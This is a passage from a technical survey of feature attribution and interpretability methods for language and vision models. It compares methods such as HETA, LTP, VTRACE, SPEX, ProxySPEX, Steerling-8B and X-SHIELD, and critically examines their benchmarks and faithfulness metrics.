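Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 14B and Llama-3.1 70B. The tasks were to recall a related word after distracting sentences (LongRA), explain a character's motives (TellMeWhy) and continue a biography (WikiBio). For every model and task, HETA scored highest on Soft-NC and Soft-NS, two measures computed by randomly removing tokens with probabilities based on their attribution scores. With GPT-J on LongRA, HETA's Soft-NC was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next-best method.

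HETA's lead was much smaller on ordinary deletion and insertion tests with the same model and task. It scored 0.60 and 0.51, compared with 0.59 and 0.49 for GiLOT, a method based on optimal transport, and 0.52 and 0.42 for Integrated Gradients.

They also built 2,000 paragraphs that join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story. HETA scored 4.80 with GPT-J, and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, scored 3.60. The attributions for each paragraph add up to 1, so by this definition no score can exceed 1. The reported numbers must be on a different scale, which makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret.

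Another experiment replaced each highly ranked token's internal contribution to the prediction with one from a reference run, and measured how far the log-probability fell. With GPT-J, HETA's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with these drops, compared with 0.53 for HETA without attention flow and 0.41 for gradients. This is better evidence than the paragraph scores, because it doesn't assume which words the model should use.

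HETA takes a lot of computation. Generating 1,000 explanations with GPT-J for texts of 2,048 tokens took 1,280 seconds. Approximating the curvature and dividing the text into overlapping windows cut that to 610 seconds with little loss in the deletion score.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), by Jantsch and colleagues, is closer to LRP. A language model calculates an output token's logit as the dot product of the model's final internal vector and a vector that represents the token. LTP passes this second vector, called the target, backward through a linear version of the network. An input token's score is the dot product of its own vector and the target that arrives at its position. LTP needs one forward and one backward pass to score every input token, and it can score internal parts of the network in the same run.

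When the network multiplies two quantities, LTP divides the target between them using weights that add up to 1. In attention, it uses three weights, for the query, key and value. These weights determine how features share an interaction, much as the path does in Integrated Gradients. In the small model, equal weights give scores of 2.5 and 3.5, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 3.4 and 2.6. Readers cannot tell from either pair of scores that the features interact. Showing that requires a method that scores interactions directly. LTP also uses AttnLRP's approach to softmax, so its scores do not satisfy completeness.

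The tests resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and replace the removed token vectors with zeros. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives the area under the probability curve for keeping the top-ranked tokens minus the area for removing them, so higher values are better.

| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD (reading) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
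| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass, which passes each token's contribution forward | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |

LTP's advantage was large on film reviews but small on SQuAD, where simply averaging the model's attention weights did almost as well. The comparison also leaves out AttnLRP, which treats softmax the same way as LTP, so it doesn't show how much LTP's other changes add.

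### How the rankings change with the model

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, compared HETA and AttnLRP on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write out their reasoning before answering. They also introduced VTRACE, a method for following evidence through that reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Score the direct influence of each token on every later token, using attention and value vectors. Before this, subtract the average value vector of all image tokens or all question tokens, so that the scores reflect what sets each token apart.
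2. Add up the influence along every path through intermediate tokens. If W is the table of direct influences, the total is W + W² + W³ + …, which equals (I − W)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Mask the image, the question and then both, and record how much less likely the response becomes. Rescale the image scores so that the totals for image and text match these effects, dividing any shared effect with Shapley values.

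Suppose a patch has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and 0.5 on a word in the reasoning, and that word has an influence of 0.8 on the answer. The patch's total influence on the answer is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. In one photograph, a patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence and second once VTRACE included every path. Removing the indirect paths lowered VTRACE's average insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.470. Omitting the final rescaling instead lowered it only to 0.602.

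The next table averages insertion scores over the three benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues used with all four models. It combines tests on image patches alone with tests on patches and question words together.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| AttnLRP | 0.552 | 0.544 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.538 | 0.529 | 0.639 | 0.670 |
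| HETA | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| ReAgent | 0.436 | 0.417 | 0.433 | 0.463 |

(Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.)

On Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model in the study, HETA scored below AttnLRP in all 12 insertion tests across six benchmarks, and ranked seventh or last of eight methods in nine of them. This doesn't strictly contradict the results of Pramanik and colleagues, whose main comparisons did not include AttnLRP. HETA largely kept its lead over ReAgent, with a higher insertion score in 27 of 30 tests across the four models. But Attention Rollout, which did badly in Pramanik and colleagues' tests, beat HETA on Qwen3-VL-8B.

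Differences in the task could have hurt HETA. Its original tests mostly explained one predicted token, while Yuan and colleagues explained whole responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Masking one image patch may also barely change the model's output when neighbouring patches show similar content, which would make HETA's information gain less useful. The metric may matter too. Insertion uses only the ranking of the tokens, while Soft-NC and Soft-NS also depend on the sizes of the scores, and HETA's lead was already small on ranking-based tests.

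But HETA beat AttnLRP in all 12 insertion tests on the InternVL3.5 models, which used the same kind of task and the same metric. The result must therefore also depend on the model or on how well each method's code suits it. Yuan and colleagues say they followed HETA's released code, yet they describe HETA as adding second-order terms to a first-order gradient attribution, and its published formula contains no first-order gradient. If the code matches their description, they may have tested a different method from the one in the HETA paper.

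AttnLRP also requires a lot of computation for long responses, because it needs a backward pass for each generated token. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 87 GB of memory, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE.

### Why Soft-NC and Soft-NS favour larger scores

The largest leads in HETA's tests come from Soft-NC and Soft-NS, and Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in both. The measures treat each attribution as a probability. For Soft-NS, the evaluator keeps a token with probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros. For Soft-NC, the evaluator removes the token with that probability. Let Δ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and Δ₀ the distance when every token is zero. Then

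Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ / Δ₀

A faithful attribution should do well on both tests. But a method that assigns larger scores keeps more tokens in the first test and removes more in the second, which can raise both results even if it ranks tokens poorly. For a 100-word text, the first test would keep about 10 words if the scores average 0.1 and about 40 if they average 0.4.

Huang and Chan showed the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Their method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, kept 62 words and had the highest Soft-NS, 0.138.

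Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a target of 0.3, α is about 2.75, and the scores become roughly 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002. The correction preserves the order of the scores and makes every method keep the same expected number of words. They repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

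After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both Llama and Mistral, but no method clearly led. On Llama, DeepLIFT, an older method that propagates differences from a reference input, averaged 0.505 and Integrated Gradients 0.504, compared with 0.427 for random scores. ReAgent had the second-lowest average on both models, with 0.459 on Llama and 0.419 on Mistral, although Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save time.

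The corrected Soft-NC is harder to trust. On short film reviews with Mistral, random scores did better than all eight attribution methods. Grad-ELLM had the best average on Llama, 0.919, but this depends on its score of 2.398 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, it scored 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), plain attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552).

At least two published evaluations rely on the uncorrected measures. One is in the 2024 paper that introduced ReAgent and adapted the measures to generated text. The other is HETA's, which uses them for its main results, its component tests and part of its evidence for stability. The bias may not explain HETA's lead, because HETA's attention flow adds up to 1 over all tokens. Its scores could therefore be small, which would count against it unless the researchers rescaled them. Settling this would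 require rerunning the comparison with equal averages. The bias does not affect the order-based tests of LTP and VTRACE, which remove the same number of tokens for every method.

The corrected measures still rely on out-of-distribution inputs, in which zeros replace words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging over the words to which the model assigns high probability in the gap. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its average probability over those words. If a response has a probability of 0.9 with the original word and 0.18 on average, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. Like the conditional average in SHAP, this score can understate how much the model relies on a word, since it is zero whenever the other words make that word certain.

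## Scoring interactions between features with SPEX and ProxySPEX

The best additive fit to the small model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂ has an R² of 0.89, and only a separate term for the interaction can supply the other 0.11. The full set of Fourier terms includes one for each pair of features, which OddSHAP leaves out. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is missing and −1 if it is present. On all four coalitions,

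f = 2.25 − 1.25·z₁ − 1.75·z₂ + 0.75·z₁·z₂

The first three terms are the best additive fit. Fourier terms are uncorrelated across the full set of coalitions, so each term's share of the variance is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients except the constant's. The interaction's share is 0.5625 / 5.1875, or about 0.11.

Some models' outputs depend entirely on interactions between features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Her acting never fails to impress", where additive methods score "never" and "fails" as positive words. In an idealised version, a classifier outputs 1 when both words are present or both are missing, and −1 when only one is present. The output is then z₁·z₂, where each z is 1 if the word is present and −1 if it is missing. Both words have a Shapley value of 0, and no additive rule predicts the outputs better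 than a constant.

### What an interaction score means

Fourier coefficients are awkward to interpret. The 0.75 in the small model means the output tends to be higher when x₁ and x₂ are both present or both missing than when only one is present. Interaction indices convert these coefficients into more familiar quantities. For the small model, the main indices all give the pair a score of 3, but they can disagree when more than two features interact. The table shows their scores for x₁·x₂·x₃, which is 1 only when all three features are present.

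| Index | Each pair | All three | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 1 | The effect that appears only once the whole set is present |
| Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices | ½ | 1 | Joint effect beyond the separate effects, averaged over coalitions of the other features |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | ⅓ | – | The same effect, with larger interactions divided equally among their pairs |
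| Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | ½ | – | Coefficients of the best-fitting function with single features and pairs |

(Faith-Shap resembles Faith-Banzhaf but weights the coalitions as KernelSHAP does.) An interaction score therefore means little without the name of the index.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

The obvious way to estimate interactions, listing them all and fitting a regression, is impractical for long inputs. A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words, 166 million triples and over 8 trillion sets of five. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the methods that list interactions could handle pairs only for inputs with up to 63 features.

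SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids the list by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few features. It works as follows:

1. Set up eight switches, each of which toggles a random half of the words. Run the model with every combination of switches, which gives 2⁸ = 256 masked texts.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This produces 256 sums, and each of the text's 2ⁿ coefficients falls into exactly one of them. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
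3. Choose a group of words and flip them in all 256 masks, so that present words go missing and missing words return. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words. Repeat this with other groups until the pattern of signs identifies the set.
4. Estimate the coefficient and subtract it from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so repeat the search.

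Suppose one sum contains only the coefficient for the pair "never" and "fails". Flipping "never" reverses the sum's sign, while flipping "impress" does not. Testing 1,000 words one at a time would take 1,000 rounds. SPEX tests groups of words chosen using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communication, and needs 55 rounds.

The code also helps correct errors caused by noise. Small coefficients in the same sum can reverse some of the signs, but the basic decoder always recovers a set if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the set is at most five. A two-word interaction can therefore be recovered despite three wrong signs. A more elaborate decoder also uses how clear each sign is and can sometimes correct more errors.

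SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of switches. For a 1,000-word text, that takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls, counting the unflipped round. The calls can run in parallel because the masks do not depend on earlier outputs, but there are still too many to be practical for many large models.

### How ProxySPEX uses boosted trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls by also assuming that important interactions have important subsets. To check this, they took the feature sets with the largest coefficients that SPEX had found for film reviews and captioned images, and removed one feature at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

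This hierarchy may come partly from the Fourier terms themselves. The product x₁·x₂·x₃ has eight Fourier coefficients, all of size ⅛, even though no single feature or pair has any effect unless the rest are present. The hierarchy therefore doesn't show that the model responds to the smaller sets separately, but it does make the coefficients easier to find.

ProxySPEX masks random halves of the input, fits boosted trees to the outputs and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. For a single tree that reproduces the small model, splitting first on x₁ and then on x₂, the calculation is:

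1. With x₁ missing, the outputs are 0 without x₂ and 2 with it, which is 1 − z₂.
2. With x₁ present, the outputs are 1 and 6, which is 3.5 − 2.5·z₂.
3. Average the two expressions, which gives 2.25 − 1.75·z₂.
4. Subtract the second expression from the first, halve the result and multiply it by z₁. This gives −1.25·z₁ + 0.75·z₁·z₂.

Adding the results of steps 3 and 4 gives the same four coefficients as before. For an ensemble, ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees and keeps the largest ones. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit on the reviews and captioned images. ProxySPEX then refits those coefficients to the model's outputs if cross-validation shows an improvement.

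Trees suit hierarchies because they grow one split at a time, and each split has to reduce the error. For the idealised double negative, z₁·z₂, a first split on either word doesn't reduce the error, so a tree would be unlikely to choose either one from among hundreds of words. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that boosted trees poorly fit an artificial function made of ten five-feature terms and no smaller ones.

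### Predicting the output for new masks

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by using it to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per input. They used DistilBERT for the film reviews, with words as features, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, and the features were words. HotpotQA questions require combining several articles, and the features were sentences. For DROP and HotpotQA, the value function measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer. The table shows the average R² for each method. All methods used the same number of training masks.

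| Task and input length | SPEX | Banzhaf values | SHAP | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
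| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

(A dash means that the inputs were too long for any of the interaction indices.)

The comparison with Banzhaf values is the most informative because they are additive scores from a regression on uniformly random masks, the same kind the test uses. The gap between them and SPEX therefore mainly reflects what interactions add. It was large for short texts but only 0.04 for DROP questions of 256 to 511 words. SHAP's negative values count less against it, because completeness doesn't require its scores to predict half-masked texts well. Where an interaction index could run, SPEX was about as accurate, though on HotpotQA it was slightly less accurate than Faith-Banzhaf at two of the three lengths.

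Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer examples of the same three tasks, and on pairs of images and captions with CLIP, a model that measures how well they match. (Their main text and appendix name different Llama models for the two question-answering tasks.) For an input with n features, they used between 2·n·log₂(n) and 8·n·log₂(n) training masks, or about 6,900 to 28,000 for 400 words. On average, ProxySPEX's R² on 1,000 new masks was 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, an additive regression that sets small coefficients to zero. The gap widened with more masks because LASSO stopped improving.

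At these budgets, SPEX matched LASSO only with the largest number of masks. It needed about ten times as many calls as ProxySPEX to reach the same R² on the reviews and captions. ProxySPEX's overall speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees takes time.

R² on new masks tests faithfulness directly by comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs. The comparison uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But the result applies only to the kind of mask tested. When each word has a 50% chance of being removed, about 95% of the masks for a 400-word review remove between 180 and 220 words. The test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing one word or one sentence from the full review. Half-masked reviews are also out-of-distribution inputs.

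Random masks also give little weight to long phrases. Suppose one word adds 1 to the output, and a separate five-word phrase adds 1 only if it is complete. Removing the single word or any word of the phrase from the original text lowers the output by 1. But only one mask in 32 leaves the phrase intact, so the phrase contributes about 0.03 to the output's variance, while the single word contributes 0.25. An explanation that left out the phrase would still have an R² of 0.89.

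### How accurate the interaction scores are

Scores for individual interactions can be inaccurate even when predictions are good. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates with exact interaction indices on most of its 54 datasets. It identifies two sources of error in ProxySPEX. ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its trees, which may differ from the model's no matter how many masks it uses, and it discards small coefficients.

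The version they tested keeps just enough coefficients to account for 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients. If the interaction in the small model were 1 instead of 3, this rule would drop it, even though it would still contribute a quarter of the output of 4. On one dataset with 85 features, even a 99.9% threshold discarded over 48% of the coefficients.

ProxySHAP instead calculates the chosen index directly from the leaves of the trees, so it doesn't have to discard anything. It can also correct the result using the trees' residuals, as RegressionMSR does for Shapley values. The correction generally helped when there were fewer than 30 features. With more features or larger interactions, it often added more noise than it removed, unless the budget was very large.

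ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP's regression to interactions, sometimes did better on datasets with roughly 30 features and large budgets. To make the comparison fair, Thies and colleagues gave both tree-based methods the same default settings, so ProxySPEX ran without its usual tuning. Many of the models they explained were tree ensembles, which may favour both methods, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks.

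For ordinary Shapley values, ProxySPEX has an advantage only when evaluations are very scarce. In the PolySHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues note that it beats KernelSHAP with fewer than five evaluations per feature but is only comparable with more. The R² tests of ProxySPEX all used more, roughly 12 to 72 evaluations per feature. In the OddSHAP benchmark, with about 100 evaluations per feature, Fumagalli and colleagues found that uncorrected boosted trees had a larger error than LeverageSHAP on seven of the eight games, including DistilBERT, where the error was nearly five times as large.

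This is compatible with ProxySPEX's good R² results, because predicting a model's outputs and scoring individual features require different information. The term 0.75·z₁·z₂ is necessary for predicting the small model's outputs, but it has no effect on the Shapley values, which depend only on terms with an odd number of features. There is therefore little reason to use ProxySPEX to get one score per feature. Showing which features work together requires a longer explanation.

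### Using a long list of interactions

A SPEX explanation can be very long. SPEX returned an average of 370 coefficients for reviews of 8 to 15 words and 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret. Showing only the few largest coefficients makes the list readable, but the R² is for the full list, and a shorter one may predict much less accurately.

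A program can use all the terms of the fitted function at once. Butler and colleagues had an optimiser search the function for the set of r features whose removal should change the output most. This avoids a limitation of the deletion test, because the search can choose a pair that doesn't include the best single feature. Removing the sets chosen with ProxySPEX changed the models' outputs over 20% more than removing those chosen with LASSO.

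A reader can also treat a large interaction as a hypothesis and test it by editing the text. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley headed away from the five people, which left no good reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever".

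In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) then replaced the words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than another masking test would be, because the edited question is ordinary English. However, they tested only one question. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether the model's error depended on all four words.

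Some of the other examples mainly show that the interactions are plausible. On HotpotQA, SPEX's top interactions matched the sentences people marked as necessary more often than Faith-Banzhaf's and Faith-Shap's did, but the model may not have relied on those sentences. ProxySPEX also found interactions among an image classifier's training images, such as near-duplicates that add little to each other. These look sensible, but that doesn't establish that the images affected the classifier in that way.

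Masking is less of a problem when the user plans to remove the masked parts, because the masked model is then the one the user will run, and the explanation should predict its behaviour. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features, and measured accuracy on 120 history questions with 5,000 random subsets of the heads switched on. They used ProxySPEX to decide which heads to delete. On the 111 remaining questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random subsets, at every level of pruning and in all three groups of layers they tried.

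## Training the model so that it can be explained

Developers can reduce the problem of out-of-distribution inputs by training a model on texts or images with gaps, so that it learns to handle them. This approach changes the model so that a simple explanation method, such as masking one word at a time, gives accurate results, whereas most of the methods described so far improve the explanation and leave the model unchanged.

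*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of interventions ("agreement"), and the training must have covered those interventions ("validity").

Training a model on inputs with features set to zero makes its outputs on such inputs meaningful, but attribution methods can still disagree when features interact. An example is the model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂, explained at (1, 1), if its training included many inputs with zeros. The deletion scores of 4 and 5 exactly predict how much the output falls when either feature is removed alone, but they predict a fall of 9 when both are removed, and the actual fall is 6. The Shapley values of 2.5 and 3.5 correctly predict the fall of 6 but underestimate the effect of each single removal by 1.5. No additive scores can predict all three removals, because the model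 still contains the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

### Fine-tuning a classifier on masked text

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) wanted a removal test without ROAR's retraining. They worked with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Such models are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while a removal test may mask all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can also erase what a model has learned about the mask token. When every token was masked, ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers did worse than always picking the most common class.

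One remedy is to leave half the texts in each training batch intact and mask tokens in the other half. For each text in the masked half, the program picks a random rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. Average performance on complete texts across 16 datasets did not fall. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on artificial stories.

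Removal tests mask words based on an explanation, not at random, so training on random masks might not cover the masks they use. Madsen and colleagues therefore compared the model's internal activations on texts masked according to each explanation with its activations on randomly masked texts. With masked fine-tuning, they found almost no sign that the inputs were out of distribution. This check can miss out-of-distribution inputs, but few other studies of removal tests check for them.

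They then masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps, recalculating the scores after each one. The table gives the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage. Higher is better, and a negative value means the method did worse than random masking.

| Method | Film reviews (SST2) | Artificial stories (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |
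| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time, ignoring signs | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, ignoring signs | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |

The search does best partly because it optimises the test directly. Masking one token at a time doesn't, yet it still did far better than Integrated Gradients on film reviews. The sign of an attribution matters a great deal on these reviews, because masking only the words that support a label can push the classifier towards the opposite label.

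These results don't show that masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful. Showing that would require running the same test on an ordinarily fine-tuned model, where Madsen and colleagues consider it invalid. They instead compare their results with a version of ROAR. On a scale where 100 means reaching the fully masked performance immediately, unsigned Integrated Gradients scored 45.3 on film reviews, compared with 32.9 under ROAR, and 98.3 on the stories, compared with 42.0. But the two tests use different trained models, so the higher scores could reflect better explanations or a better test.

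Masked training also determines what "missing" means, perhaps not in the way the user wants. A classifier trained on randomly masked texts learns to estimate the label from the remaining words, which brings it close to the conditional average in SHAP. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always agree in the data, each being 1 half of the time, and a model trained with masks learns the small model's outputs. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is masked, the model will infer the missing value and still output 6. If both are masked, it will output the average, 3. Masking one feature at a time therefore gives both features a score of zero, even though the prediction depends on them.

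Those zero scores are faithful, since the model can do without either feature if it has the other. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a protected characteristic could still be misled if another feature carries the same information. Recalculating the scores after each masking step helps, because the second feature becomes important once the first is masked.

### Steerling-8B

Andreas Madsen later worked at Guide Labs on Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model behind *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model learned to handle gaps from the start of training instead of during fine-tuning. Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 GPUs, and training then continued on another 150 billion tokens.

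Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to predict the original tokens after a random share of them is masked. The text is divided into blocks of 64 tokens, each with its own masking rate, and the model generates one block at a time by filling in masks. The model therefore learns to treat a mask token as missing information about that position. During instruction tuning, the model only had to learn to predict the answers, but Guide Labs masked tokens in the prompts too, so that masking a word would remain a valid way to remove it from a prompt.

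Steerling-8B scores input tokens with Integrated Gradients, using the mask's vector as the reference input. Training used whole tokens and whole masks, never mixtures of their vectors, so it covered only the ends of the path between the mask and the token, although the paper describes the path as made of states the model trained on.

Whether a token's score matches the effect of masking it depends on a detail that the published formula doesn't specify. If only that token moves from mask to word while the others stay fixed, the two are equal, apart from numerical error. In the small model, the scores are then 4 and 5, and masking each token once would give the same numbers with less computation. If all the tokens move together, as in ordinary Integrated Gradients, the scores are 2.5 and 3.5 and can differ from the effect of masking any single token. None of the paper's four interpretability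 metrics compares the input scores with the effects of masking, so they don't show how well the scores meet the first condition.

The metrics concern a second kind of attribution. Before choosing a token, Steerling-8B splits its last internal vector into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. The names come from a library of over 33,000 concepts, with which Guide Labs labelled the training text automatically. Each token's logit is then an exact sum:

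logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

This sum is exact whatever the model has learned, because the residual is defined as everything the concepts leave out. The scores also exactly predict the effect of deleting a concept, provided the residual stays fixed. Recalculating the residual after the deletion would restore what had just been removed.

The share of the logit that comes from concepts is therefore more informative than exactness. It was 87.6% after the second stage of training and 89.3% after instruction tuning. The share is calculated from absolute values and includes unnamed concepts, so it can be high even when the concepts explain little. If the named concepts contribute 10, the unnamed ones −9 and the residual 1, the share is 95%, but the residual is half of the final logit of 2. The measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts worsened during instruction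 tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86.

A concept's name can be incomplete even if its score is right. A variable called "sports" might also carry information about gender, and its score would then correctly predict the effect of deleting the variable but not the effect of the topic of sports. Guide Labs tried to limit this problem by often replacing the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during pretraining. It phased out the replacement in later stages because labels are not available when the model is in use. Before instruction tuning, the model's named concepts received an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 from a language model that judged whether each one raised the probability of suitable words.

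An experiment with steering shows why validity matters. Steering adds a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors to bring the concept into the generated text. Pretraining did not include steering, and about a third of the concepts failed to activate at any strength. Guide Labs then compared short training runs of 10 billion tokens with and without teaching the model to respond to added directions. This training raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale of 0 to 2, but raised the presence of the target concept only from 1.21 to 1.24. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. The ratings show that the model responds to an intervention, but they don't show that its attributions predict the size of the response.

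### What Steerling-8B costs in capability

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that were released between 2023 and 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other instruction-tuned models averaged 45.4%. One of the five, LLaDA, scored 54.7%. It is also a masked diffusion model but has no concept layer.

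Differences in data and computation could explain much of these gaps. For a fairer comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation. However, the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone and only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The paper acknowledges that this puts the smallest models with concepts at a disadvantage, which makes their improvement with size look steeper. Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts, so the layer's effect on performance at full size is extrapolated from the smaller models.

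The same experiments don't show how much training on text with gaps hurts performance, because both diffusion models were trained with masking and the paper measures their loss differently from that of ordinary language models. Too much masking, however, clearly hurt performance. As pretraining gradually raised the typical masking rate to 80%, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. In a follow-up run of 10 billion tokens, drawing masking rates evenly raised the score from 29.8% to 41.6%, while keeping them near 80% lowered it to 28.0%. Removal tests need a model that can handle heavy masking, but a model trained on little else gets too little practice with full context.

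### Penalising reliance on low-scoring features

Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, proposed a training penalty for image classifiers that deals with agreement more directly. A plain gradient can be near zero for a feature whose removal would change the output a lot, as in the network whose output stops rising once its input reaches 1. X-SHIELD discourages the classifier from behaving like this:

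1. Divide the image into 64 squares and score each by the size of its gradient.
2. Replace the lowest-scoring squares with the image's mean colour. At a typical setting of 3%, this hides about two squares.
3. Compare the predicted probabilities p for the original image with the probabilities q for the altered one, and add this penalty to the training loss:

Σ (p − q) · log(p / q)

The sum runs over the classes. With two classes, a drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 0.08, and a drop to 0.5 adds about 0.88. The classifier can reduce the penalty by relying less on the low-scoring squares or by giving them larger gradients. Either way, a low score becomes better evidence that a square can be removed. However, deletion tests remove the most important squares first, and the training doesn't cover images that lack those squares.

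X-SHIELD was more accurate than ordinary training in 13 of 14 combinations of network and dataset. Most of these results use the best of several hiding rates, which favours X-SHIELD. On ImageNet, which had only one setting, the larger network's accuracy rose from 78.87% to 79.89%. But hiding random squares also gave 79.89%, and Luengo and Herrera found no significant difference between the two methods across all the datasets. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from hiding part of the image, regardless of which part.

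X-SHIELD's explanations were evaluated by running LIME ten times on each of 300 test images per dataset. Networks trained with X-SHIELD did better than those trained with random hiding on four of five measures. The clearest practical benefit was that LIME's scores varied less between runs. Two of the other measures test how well LIME's surrogate matches the network at and near the original image, and both kinds of training scored close to the maximum on those. Random hiding did better on the fifth measure, which tests whether the explanation still matches the network at the closest altered image that changes the predicted class.

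Luengo and Herrera did not report these five measures for ordinarily trained networks. The experiments therefore support choosing low-scoring squares over random ones, but not the broader claim that X-SHIELD makes a network easier to explain than ordinary training does.

### Adversarial training and smoother maps

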